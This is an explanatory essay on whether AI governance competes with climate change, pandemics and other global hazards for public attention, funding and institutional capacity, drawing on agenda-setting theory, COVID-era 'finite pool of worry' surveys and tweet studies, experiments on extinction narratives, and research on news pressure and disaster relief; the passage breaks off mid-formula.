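# Does AI governance become harder when it competes with climate change and other global hazards?

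## What does it mean for global hazards to compete?

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could do severe harm across the world, whether or not humanity would recover. The usual examples are climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these may also be existential hazards, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people and left the rest to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

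Much of the literature uses the term "existential risk" for the narrower idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and in 2020 another philosopher, Toby Ord, defined it as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that this definition covers more than extinction. It also includes a collapse from which societies never recover and a lasting dystopia. Ord's list of possible sources includes asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear weapons, pandemics, biotechnology, runaway climate change, biodiversity loss and unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose values diverge from humanity's. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century at one in ten.

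Climate change plainly could do severe harm across the world, but researchers disagree about whether it could end humanity or ruin its prospects for good. Even if it couldn't, it might still be what Ord calls an existential risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity's prospects by itself but makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push them towards nuclear or biological weapons. A much hotter world could also be a risk factor, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI systems of the kind already in use in 2022 could be one too.

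AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI. Examples include a law that requires developers to report accidents, a public institute that tests new models, and a treaty that limits AI in weapons. All of these need time and money that could otherwise go to work on other global hazards.

### What there is to compete for

Global hazards compete only in the sense that the people and organisations who work on them compete for three things.

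Global hazards compete most obviously for attention, which includes news coverage, ministers' time and the thought voters give to an issue when they choose a party. Salience, the prominence of an issue in people's minds or on an agenda, differs from worry. Someone may tell a pollster that she is very worried about nuclear war and then not think about it again for months.

Money comes from public budgets, research funds and private donors. Institutional capacity is the staff, expertise, legal powers, budget and meeting time that a body has for its tasks. Money is only part of this capacity. A finance ministry can double a regulator's budget in a year, but the regulator may need several more years to find people who can examine an AI model or a reactor design. A larger budget also doesn't allow a committee to discuss two subjects at the same time.

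Crowding out occurs when a rise in one issue causes another to receive less attention, money or capacity. Spillover occurs when a rise in one issue causes a rise in another. Two issues are independent when neither affects the other. The relation can differ by resource. For example, a burst of news about AI could push climate change off the front pages without reducing the climate ministry's staff. The relation can also differ by direction, since a large, established issue could easily crowd out a small new one that may have little effect on it.

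### How issues reach an agenda

Political scientists and sociologists worked on the competition between issues long before AI was one of them. Three of their ideas matter most here.

*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a cycle of public interest in problems. A problem often exists for years while only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event brings it to everyone's notice, and the public is both frightened and confident that the government can fix it. Gradually people learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the causes of the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that make smog. Interest declines because people become discouraged or bored, or prefer not to think about the problem. By then a newer issue has usually caused alarm and draws attention away. The older problem then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional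 revivals of interest.

In this account, people tire of a problem because of its costs, and a newer problem speeds up a decline that has already begun. So if concern about climate change falls as concern about AI rises, AI may not be the cause. Governments also create agencies and programmes while interest in a problem is high, and these almost always persist. Downs therefore thought that a problem that had been through the cycle would receive more attention and effort, on average, than one the public had yet to discover. If he was right, hazards that caught the public's attention decades ago have a head start over AI in capacity, regardless of current news coverage.

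Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on the 2,071 times between 1933 and 1982 that the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The environment peaked in the 1970s, with two thirds of all its changes. In five areas that had peaked earlier, including defence, welfare and transportation, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs, but less strongly than the figure suggests, because Peters and Hogwood had picked out those areas for their marked rise. They did not include housing, which also peaked in the 1940s and had about the same count in later decades as in the 1930s.

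Downs was writing about American domestic problems, and his scheme only partly fits global hazards. He expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority but not the majority. A pandemic doesn't meet that condition, because the majority suffers too. A future AI catastrophe meets it only in the sense that the majority isn't suffering, since nobody has suffered from it yet.

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk gave competition a larger role. They treated public attention as a scarce resource that is limited within "public arenas" such as the news media, legislatures, courts, foundations and research communities. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit to the number of problems it can deal with at a time. A later article, *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, explains that the kind of limit varies by arena: newspapers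 have limited column space, congressional committees can hold only so many hearings, and private foundations have limited discretionary income. These limits correspond closely to attention, capacity and money.

The result is a steep hierarchy. In the summary by Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, a few problems become celebrities, a larger number hold some public attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most remain on the margins. But the model also includes a force that counters crowding out within a single subject. Attention in one arena increases attention in others, so a problem that gets newspaper coverage has a better chance in the legislature, and the hearings then generate more coverage.

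Carrying capacity limits the total attention that problems can get, but it doesn't determine which problem loses attention when a new one arrives. If a newspaper gives an extra page to AI, the page may come from climate coverage or from football coverage.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when three largely separate streams come together: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood, which changes with elections and campaigns. He called such a moment a policy window. A window may open after a disaster or a change of government, but it usually closes soon, and advocates who have no proposal ready will miss it. On this view, a war or an epidemic that filled a legislature's calendar for six months would usually do little harm to AI governance, but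 it would do a great deal if a window was open at the time.

Kingdon also described the reverse effect, which he called spillover. Success in one field can open a policy window in a related field, because it sets a precedent and because the winning coalition looks for its next target. In his example, airline deregulation in the United States made it easier to deregulate trucking and railways. It is far from obvious that climate change and AI are as closely related as airlines and trucking were.

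### Share and level

Much confusion about competition comes from mixing up two measurements. A hypothetical legislature illustrates the difference. Its committees hold 100 hearings one year and 150 a few years later.

| Subject | Earlier hearings | Earlier share | Later hearings | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 10 | 10% | 12 | 8% |
| AI | 2 | 2% | 9 | 6% |
| Everything else | 88 | 88% | 129 | 86% |
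| Total | 100 | 100% | 150 | 100% |

Climate change has lost a fifth of its share of the agenda but gained two hearings. A campaigner could complain that AI has been taking some of climate's share, a committee chair could answer that climate has never had so much time, and both would be right. Shares must add up to 100%, so when one rises, another has to fall, even if every subject is receiving more time than before. The level, here the number of hearings, can rise for every subject at once as long as the total can grow.

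The same thing happens in real records. The decade columns that Peters and Hogwood published add up to 566 organisational changes in the 1940s, 19 of them in transportation, and 293 in the 1950s, 20 of them in transportation. Transportation's share doubled, from about 3% to about 7%, with only one additional event, mainly because defence fell from 250 events to 81 after the Second World War.

The level is the better measure if the question is whether a climate committee has enough time to do its work. Share may be better where the total is fixed, as with the front page of a newspaper, or where advocates care about rank. Both leave out quality, so twelve hearings can be worth less than ten. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) studied close to 22,000 hearings that committees of the US Congress held between 1971 and 2010, and found that the quality of information from hearings had declined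 rapidly on some issues and much less on others.

### What would have happened otherwise

A rise or fall in the level does not show whether crowding out occurred. The definition requires causation, so we would have to compare what climate change received with what it would have received if AI had not risen, and nobody can observe the latter.

In the invented legislature, the same record, in which climate hearings rose from ten to 12, is consistent with crowding out, spillover or independence, depending on what would have happened without the surge of interest in AI. If the committees would have kept climate at its old 10% of a growing agenda, it would have had 15 hearings. AI then displaced three, which is crowding out even though the number of climate hearings rose. If climate would have stayed at ten hearings, and the debate about AI led members to look at the electricity its data centres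 use, then AI added two climate hearings, which is spillover. If there would have been 12 anyway, the two subjects are independent.

Attention to climate change and AI can also rise or fall together because of a shared cause. A new government interested in science might increase attention to both, which would look like spillover, and an economic crisis might reduce attention to both. Cause and effect can also run backwards. If climate hearings fall because a major climate law has just passed, the free slots may go to AI, and the data will look as if AI had displaced climate change.

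Researchers have several ways of estimating the missing number. They can randomly assign people to read about one threat and then measure their concern about another. This is one way to test the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people can worry only so much. Researchers can't randomise wars or epidemics, so those who study news and legislation look for crises whose timing was unrelated to the issue they are following, or compare places that a crisis hit with places that it did not hit. Public arguments most often rely on simple before-and-after comparisons, which are the weakest evidence.

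### The complaint from both sides

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the reduction of the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war" (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention climate change, although climate scientists also signed it. Pandemics and nuclear war are given only as examples, so the omission does not necessarily mean that the signatories considered climate change less important. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, asked for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war,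 but did not propose taking any of that effort away from another hazard.

In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (2023), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued that global hazards compete for limited resources. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, academics have limited capacity, and funding has to go to the problems society ranks highest. Attention is also limited, and it tends to cluster because people take cues from one another. The researchers considered extinction by a rogue superintelligence very unlikely, but called climate change a real risk to civilisation and "perhaps even existential". They compared AI with asteroids. A large strike would be catastrophic, but societies spend little on preventing one and concentrate on more pressing work such as the transition to clean energy.

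The four authors wrote that making extinction from AI a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention and resources from the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. They were less sure that it would distract from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises, claiming only that this "seems likely". They opposed ranking research on extinction with those other causes, but did not want it to stop.

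People who work on AI safety have the same complaint in reverse. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against taking AI risk seriously, gave a section to the view that other problems should come first. They replied that the scarcity is a "false appearance", that nobody has to choose between AI safety and the rest, and that safe machines might help solve the problems sceptics would put first. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had raised a different worry, that an AI arms race between states could divert resources from other pressing issues, including existential risks. In that case, the race to build AI could take resources from AI governance as well as from everything else.

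The answer depends largely on what "priority" means. If it means a place near the top of a ranking, a new priority must push something else down. If it means that an issue deserves serious and sustained effort, a government could have more priorities this year than last. Opinion polls that use the 2023 sentence do not settle which meaning people have in mind, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing and could also agree with the same sentence about climate change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, of the 89 people who answered both before and after a Harvard talk on AI and extinction, 93% agreed with the sentence beforehand and 96% afterwards. That audience was self-selected, but 70% of 1,001 US voters polled in July 2023 also agreed.

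## Do people worry less about one threat when another grows?

Someone who becomes alarmed about AI could worry less about climate change, stay just as worried but think about it less often, or become more worried about both. Psychologists have a hypothesis for each outcome. They have tested these hypotheses mainly using the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave people all over the world a large new worry within a few weeks.

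### What each hypothesis predicts

According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, more worry about one threat means less about others. The finite pool of attention hypothesis makes a weaker claim, that attention to one threat displaces attention to others even if worry stays the same. Affect generalisation is the reverse of the finite pool of worry: alarm about one threat raises alarm about others. ("Affect" is the psychologists' word for feeling.)

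When a pandemic breaks out, they predict the following for climate change:

| Hypothesis | Attention to climate change | Worry about climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | Probably falls too | Falls |
| Finite pool of attention | Falls | Need not change |
| Affect generalisation | No clear prediction | Rises |

A fall in attention to a threat is poor evidence for a finite pool of worry, because a finite pool of attention would also cause that fall. To find out whether worry has fallen, researchers have to measure it directly.

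The finite pool of worry and affect generalisation could each be right about different pairs of threats, though not about the same pair at the same time. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, a study of 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019, allows for this by using the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe how the numbers of one species affect the growth of another. The sign of a coefficient shows whether the effect is harmful or helpful. With worries in place of species, worry about the economy could hold back worry about the environment while increasing worry about immigration. In that study, affect generalisation covers only related threats. Scientists warn about both AI and climate change, but a rogue computer program and a flood have little else in common, so it is unclear whether the two threats are related in the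 way that matters.

### Where the idea came from

Accounts differ on who introduced the phrase "finite pool of worry". The Association for Psychological Science credits the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who published their work in 1991, while *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* says another psychologist, Elke Weber, introduced it in 2006. Linville and Fischer asked people whether they would rather have two good or bad events close together or apart, and did not study global hazards. They proposed that people prefer to spread events out because they have a limited capacity for dealing with emotional events. Weber had applied the idea of a limited capacity to environmental concern by 1997.

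In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, Weber (2006) tried to explain why global warming didn't frighten people. She argued that worry drives decisions about risk, and that people who aren't alarmed about a hazard don't take precautions against it. She also advised care in raising alarm about warming, since more concern about it might mean less about other risks that also deserved it. If she was right, a successful campaign about one hazard could damage the campaign about another.

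Some early evidence came from farmers in the Argentine Pampas, whose worries about climate and about political risk moved in opposite directions. The 2008 financial crisis seemed to confirm this pattern on a much larger scale, as concern about climate change declined while people worried about their jobs and savings. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier findings by Whitmarsh and by Weber that the recession had displaced concern about the climate, and that people expressed this as doubt about whether the problem was real or serious.

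Doubt about whether the climate is warming is a reason for caution about the "finite pool of worry" interpretation. Someone with no worry left for the climate should still be able to believe that it is warming. A recession also makes climate policy harder to afford, and people who fear higher electricity bills have a motive to doubt that the policy is needed. That would fit Downs's account of costs better than a finite pool of worry. The 2008 evidence can't distinguish a limited capacity for worry from a reluctance to pay.

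### What surveys found during the pandemic

The pandemic was a better test, although it also caused a recession. It began suddenly, for reasons unrelated to people's opinions about the climate, and researchers had asked many of the same people about climate change shortly before.

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019, with quotas for age, region, education, past votes and other characteristics. In June 2020, three months into lockdown, they surveyed 1,858 of the same people again. Differences between the two surveys therefore could not come from a change of respondents, as they could in two smaller surveys from earlier in 2020.

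Three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. That is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. Answers to four of the five questions on whether climate change was real and caused by humans moved significantly towards belief, but by even smaller amounts. Doubt therefore shrank slightly in 2020, whereas it had grown in 2008.

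The researchers asked which was the bigger threat at a time when most respondents could hardly leave home because of COVID-19. For the future of the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world as a whole, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade since the financial crisis, because beliefs tend to settle as a subject becomes familiar.

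The surveys have two weaknesses as a test of the hypothesis. They asked whether climate change was serious and real, not whether people were worried about it, and the researchers called for measures based more on feeling. The 14 months between the surveys also included school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests, Australian wildfires and a British law committing the country to net-zero emissions, which could have offset any drop in concern caused by the pandemic. However, the researchers found no significant relationship between having heard of such events and changing one's mind.

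*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about climate change did not. An earlier poster on the same project (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the findings as "worry begets worry". It reports about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, with daily data from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020.

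Some of the numbers are weaker than that summary suggests. The supplement to the 2020 preprint, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, regresses people's answers on the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases. For each one-unit increase in the logarithm, worry about the economy and about jobs each rose by 0.06 points. Worry about climate change rose by only 0.01, and worry about terrorism did not measurably change. People also thought about climate change and terrorism slightly less often as cases rose. These results suggest that worry about climate change did not fall during the pandemic but hardly grew because of it.

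A much larger association appeared in a survey of 5,059 Americans. Each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with about half a point more worry about climate change, even after adjustment for party, ideology, age, income and education. This doesn't mean that one worry caused the other, because anxious people may worry more about everything. But general anxiety can't be the whole explanation, because the corresponding figure for immigration was only 0.07. Americans who feared the virus may also have been more likely to trust scientists about the climate, and adjusting for party and ideology would only partly account for that. The poster has somewhat better evidence for affect generalisation. When the same person became more worried about COVID-19, they tended to be more worried about climate change as well. This comparison removes differences in personality, but both worries could still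 have risen because the person was having a bad month.

The preprint's regressions also do not rule out a finite pool of worry. They include a separate time trend, in which worry about climate change fell by roughly a thousandth of a point per day. Cases generally rose over the same months, so if the pandemic was gradually reducing climate worry, the model could have attributed the decline to the passage of time rather than to cases.

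Such a decline did appear in Norway. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry' for climate change?*, asked 7,998 members of a national panel directly how worried they were about climate change. They compared answers from January 2020, before Norway's first detected case of the virus, with answers from January 2021, and found a small but significant fall. In the full samples, which also included people who answered only once, the average went from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

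Among the 2,065 people who also answered questions about infection, worry about catching COVID-19, or about a family member catching it, had no significant relationship with the change in climate worry. If worry about the virus had displaced worry about climate change, climate worry should have fallen most among the people who feared the virus most. People born in 1980 or later showed no significant fall in climate worry, although they were about as worried about the virus as most older groups. In January 2021, people who worried more about infection also tended to worry slightly more about climate change.

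Norway isn't an ideal place to look for the effect, because it had relatively few cases and its people weren't very worried about catching the virus. The survey also didn't measure other worries the pandemic caused, such as losing a business or spending the winter alone. These could have made people less worried about the climate even if they didn't fear infection. Still, the fall in climate worry did not last. Gregersen and colleagues note that it reached record levels in several countries, including Norway, in the second half of 2021.

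The evidence on support for policy, as distinct from worry, is mixed. In all three countries in Sisco's preprint, people who worried more about COVID-19 also supported climate policies more. Gregersen's team describes an online experiment by Ann Bostrom (not the philosopher Nick Bostrom) and colleagues, in which American participants tended to support policies on the threat they were focusing on at the time, either COVID-19 or climate change. Bostrom's team took this as evidence for a finite pool of worry, but it fits a finite pool of attention at least as well, since it concerns what people were thinking about.

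### What people posted

Social media posts show a much larger change. Evensen's team collected almost 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Even the highest month in the later period was below the lowest month in the earlier one.

Extra tweets about the pandemic explain very little of the fall in climate's share of tweets. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5% of the later total. If users had added these to their usual output and changed nothing else, the climate share would have fallen from 0.145% to about 0.143%. Counting tweets that used other words for the pandemic would raise the 1.5%, but pandemic tweets would have to make up more than half of all tweets to explain the whole fall. However, the earlier period included the climate strikes and the Australian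 fires, so the climate share started unusually high.

Stony Brook University's *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* describes a 2022 study by the political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh. They counted about 8 million tweets mentioning "climate change" in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, although Twitter gained users. They also compared individual days and weeks, controlling for media coverage, natural disasters and political events, and found that people posted less about climate change as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose.

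The fall was steeper on Facebook. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) analysed every link that users in the United States shared between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of links about climate change fell by 80% as the virus spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again. So people could still notice climate change during the pandemic when there were disasters to draw their attention to it.

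The evidence so far supports a finite pool of attention, but it is only limited evidence about worry. Smirnov and Hsieh examined emotion and found that tweets about climate change had less fear, anger and negative sentiment on days with more COVID-19 cases or deaths. They concluded that the finite pool of worry was real. A later study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), extended the method to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, using three lexicons, which are lists of words scored for the emotions they usually express. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions again declined during surges of the virus. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, which could be because people grew used to the pandemic or because their capacity for worry recovered.

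### Why the surveys and the tweets disagree

When researchers survey people about climate change, they bring the subject to mind. Twitter users post about it only if they think of it themselves, consider it worth saying and expect others to care. Posts therefore measure salience, while survey answers show what people think once someone has raised the subject. A large fall in posts is compatible with a small fall in stated worry, and the finite pool of attention hypothesis predicts this combination.

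The calmer tone of the tweets needs a different explanation, because it seems to concern worry itself. The mix of people posting may have changed. Suppose ten frightened people and ten calm people tweet about the climate on an ordinary day. On a bad day for the virus, five of the frightened people tweet about hospitals instead. The average climate tweet would then be calmer, even though nobody had become less worried about the climate. The subjects of the tweets may also have changed. Lockdowns cut traffic and pollution, and a post about clean air over a city would lower the average level of fear even if its author was as worried as before.

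Lexicons score words with little regard for context, so one that lists "positive" as a cheerful word will score "tested positive" as cheerful. Using three lexicons with different word lists makes it less likely that a single error of this kind explains the result, but none of them can measure the feelings of people who didn't post.

Surveys may be wrong too. They usually compare a few dates, so they could miss a week-long fall in worry that daily tweets might detect. Respondents may also repeat what they consider their settled opinion rather than report how they feel that day. Surges of COVID-19 probably made people think and write much less about climate change, perhaps with less feeling for a time, but did not stop them from regarding it as a serious danger. The 2025 study of tweets disputes part of this, but it acknowledges that survey research supports the finite pool of attention. *Climate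 Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence on the finite pool of worry mixed, and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms?

The best evidence on AI concerns competition between two kinds of AI risk. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction distract individual readers from the harms AI already does, as Richards and colleagues had feared. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance so they could not fit them to the results.

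The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all have the same writing style.

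Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have if it happened. The third used all three measures.

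Headlines warning of extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A version of the question with a ten-point scale gave weaker support for this effect. If people have a finite pool of worry about AI, their ratings of its immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how the headlines affected those ratings.

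| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 scale | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

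A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With so many tests, some p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

Six of the seven effects are positive, as affect generalisation predicts, but only one of them is statistically significant. The one negative effect fits the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed significance. This is plausible, since a biased hiring program may seem less important after someone has read five stories about human extinction. But the effect did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger. Each participant in the second experiment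 also rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them.

Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the two about equal in impact, which is a little surprising if they took "existential" to mean a threat to humanity's survival.

The experiments are good evidence against a large, automatic distraction effect, but they can't rule out a small one. Participants only read five headlines and answered some questions, and a year of daily stories about extinction might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every risk highly without giving anything up, as could respondents to the polls on the 2023 extinction statement. Because the control group read nothing, it is hard to know how much of any increase came from warnings about extinction and how much from reading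 about AI at all.

Above all, both kinds of risk came from AI. Affect generalisation should be most likely in this setting, because someone who already distrusts AI companies can easily add another reason for distrust. Even if fear of extinction doesn't reduce concern about biased algorithms, it might still reduce concern about floods. The researchers also measured the importance of other societal issues, which comes closer to that question, but the article reports no result for it.

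*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online commentary on the article, uses it to support a general rule of assuming that claims of distraction are false. This goes too far. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments also measured only individuals. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) treat the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

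### From a pandemic to AI

The obvious next experiment would test whether worry about AI reduces worry about climate change, or the reverse. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about AI, climate change or neither, measure their worry about both, and then ask them to make a choice that involves a tradeoff, such as how to divide a donation between the two causes. They could repeat the questions a month later to see whether any effect lasted. We know of no such experiment from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. Without one, conclusions about AI and climate change depend on how much AI resembles COVID-19.

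By June 2020 the pandemic had closed schools and confined people to their homes, but it had barely changed how serious British people thought climate change was. AI is a much less pressing concern for most people than the virus was then, so news about AI is unlikely to make them worry less about the climate.

It is much less certain that worry about AI would hold up if another threat grew. Climate change was familiar by 2020, and if Evensen and colleagues are right, that is why people kept worrying about it during the pandemic. Most people have had far less time to form a settled opinion about the dangers of AI. A pandemic or a war might therefore reduce worry about AI by more than COVID-19 reduced worry about climate change. The COVID-19 studies can't rule this out, because they all tracked worry about threats that people already knew.

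Even if worry about AI were just as durable, it might not create much pressure for regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that people broadly favour strong regulation of AI but have ranked it low among public issues, and that an issue's rank affects whether policymakers act on it. Weber expected worry to make people take precautions, but a worry that people report when asked and seldom think about otherwise gives legislators little reason to act quickly.

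## Do crises push other hazards out of the news and off legislative agendas?

People can worry more about AI without worrying less about anything else, but editors can't add a story to a half-hour television bulletin without dropping or shortening another. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) put the length of an American network bulletin at about 22 minutes without advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories. The front page of the *New York Times* regularly had seven or eight. Legislatures have a similar limit on floor time, because a chamber debates and votes on one bill at a time.

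These limits can change. Broadcasters can add channels, a website has room for more stories than a printed newspaper, and a legislature can sit into the summer. But reporters and readers have no more time when a newspaper goes online. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, followed online news, blogs and Twitter for four months after a South Korean ferry, the *Sewol*, sank in 2014. They found that subjects displaced one another there too, although none of these media was short of space.

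### How a busy news day changes what governments do

Losing news coverage matters to policy only if governments act differently without it. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tests whether they do, using American aid to victims of natural disasters abroad. It begins with two storms in India. In May 1999, a storm killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a teenager shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The networks covered the shooting and not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. American television covered that one, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

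Two storms are weak evidence, so the economists assembled data on 5,212 natural disasters that struck 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief after 19% of them, and the networks' evening news covered about 10%.

Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief. But this comparison can't show that the coverage caused the relief. A severe earthquake attracts both coverage and aid, and officials who have already decided to help may alert the press. To isolate the effect of coverage, Eisensee and Strömberg used two instrumental variables, which must affect the amount of coverage but have no other connection with relief. The first was whether the Olympic Games took place in the days after the disaster, since the networks broadcast an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day during the Games. The second, "news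 pressure", was the number of minutes that bulletins gave to their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, the top three items took up 16 and a half minutes, and NBC covered nothing else.

The Olympics don't make a flood in Bangladesh any less deadly, so if relief falls during the Games, the likely reason is that the flood gets less news coverage. The economists controlled for country, disaster type and year, and also for month, because storms and the Olympics are both seasonal.

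When the top three items ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by 5 or 6, depending on which other factors the calculation included. Only about one disaster in five received relief, so this drop amounts to at least a quarter of the usual chance. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

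If high news pressure deprives four disasters in every hundred of coverage and three in every hundred of relief, then about three quarters of the disasters that lost coverage lost relief as a result. Using both variables together, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points, but the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be as low as 20. The estimate also applies only to disasters that networks would cover on a quiet news day but not on a busy one. It does not apply to a disaster like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, whose victims were certain to get American help whatever else was on television. For the average disaster, coverage probably adds no more than about 16 points.

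Big news might also distract officials directly, rather than through television coverage. To check this, the economists removed the Olympics that had caused political disputes, such as those of 1980 and 1984, and the effect on relief was as strong as before. A major national crisis might distract an ambassador from a flood, but a slow news week is unlikely to make him more willing to declare a disaster, so they also removed the third of each year's disasters with the highest news pressure. The estimates stayed similar, though much less precise.

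An AI accident could easily follow the same pattern. One that killed thousands would reach ministers whatever else was in the news. A smaller one, such as a fault in a hospital's diagnostic system, might lead to an inquiry in a quiet week but get no response during a war. The result applies less well to legislation. In those years an ambassador could release up to $25,000 with a single decision, whereas a law on AI takes months or years, so two weeks of competing news rarely determine whether it passes.

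Some types of hazard also get more news coverage than others. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage must kill nearly 39,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that kills one. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in 135 million articles from 123 countries, with earthquakes, accidents and wildfires receiving a lot of attention and floods, droughts and extreme temperatures receiving less. Much of the harm from climate change is of the less-covered kind, as is much of the harm that critics attribute to AI today, such as thousands of biased loan decisions that can't be filmed as events. Such harms would be hard to get into the news even if nothing else were happening.

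### Which subjects lose attention

The Olympics and a flood have nothing to do with each other. Zhu studied competition among political issues, using a model in which people move between issues much as voters move between parties. In the simplest case there are two issues, and the change in the share of the public who call the first one the country's most important problem is:

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

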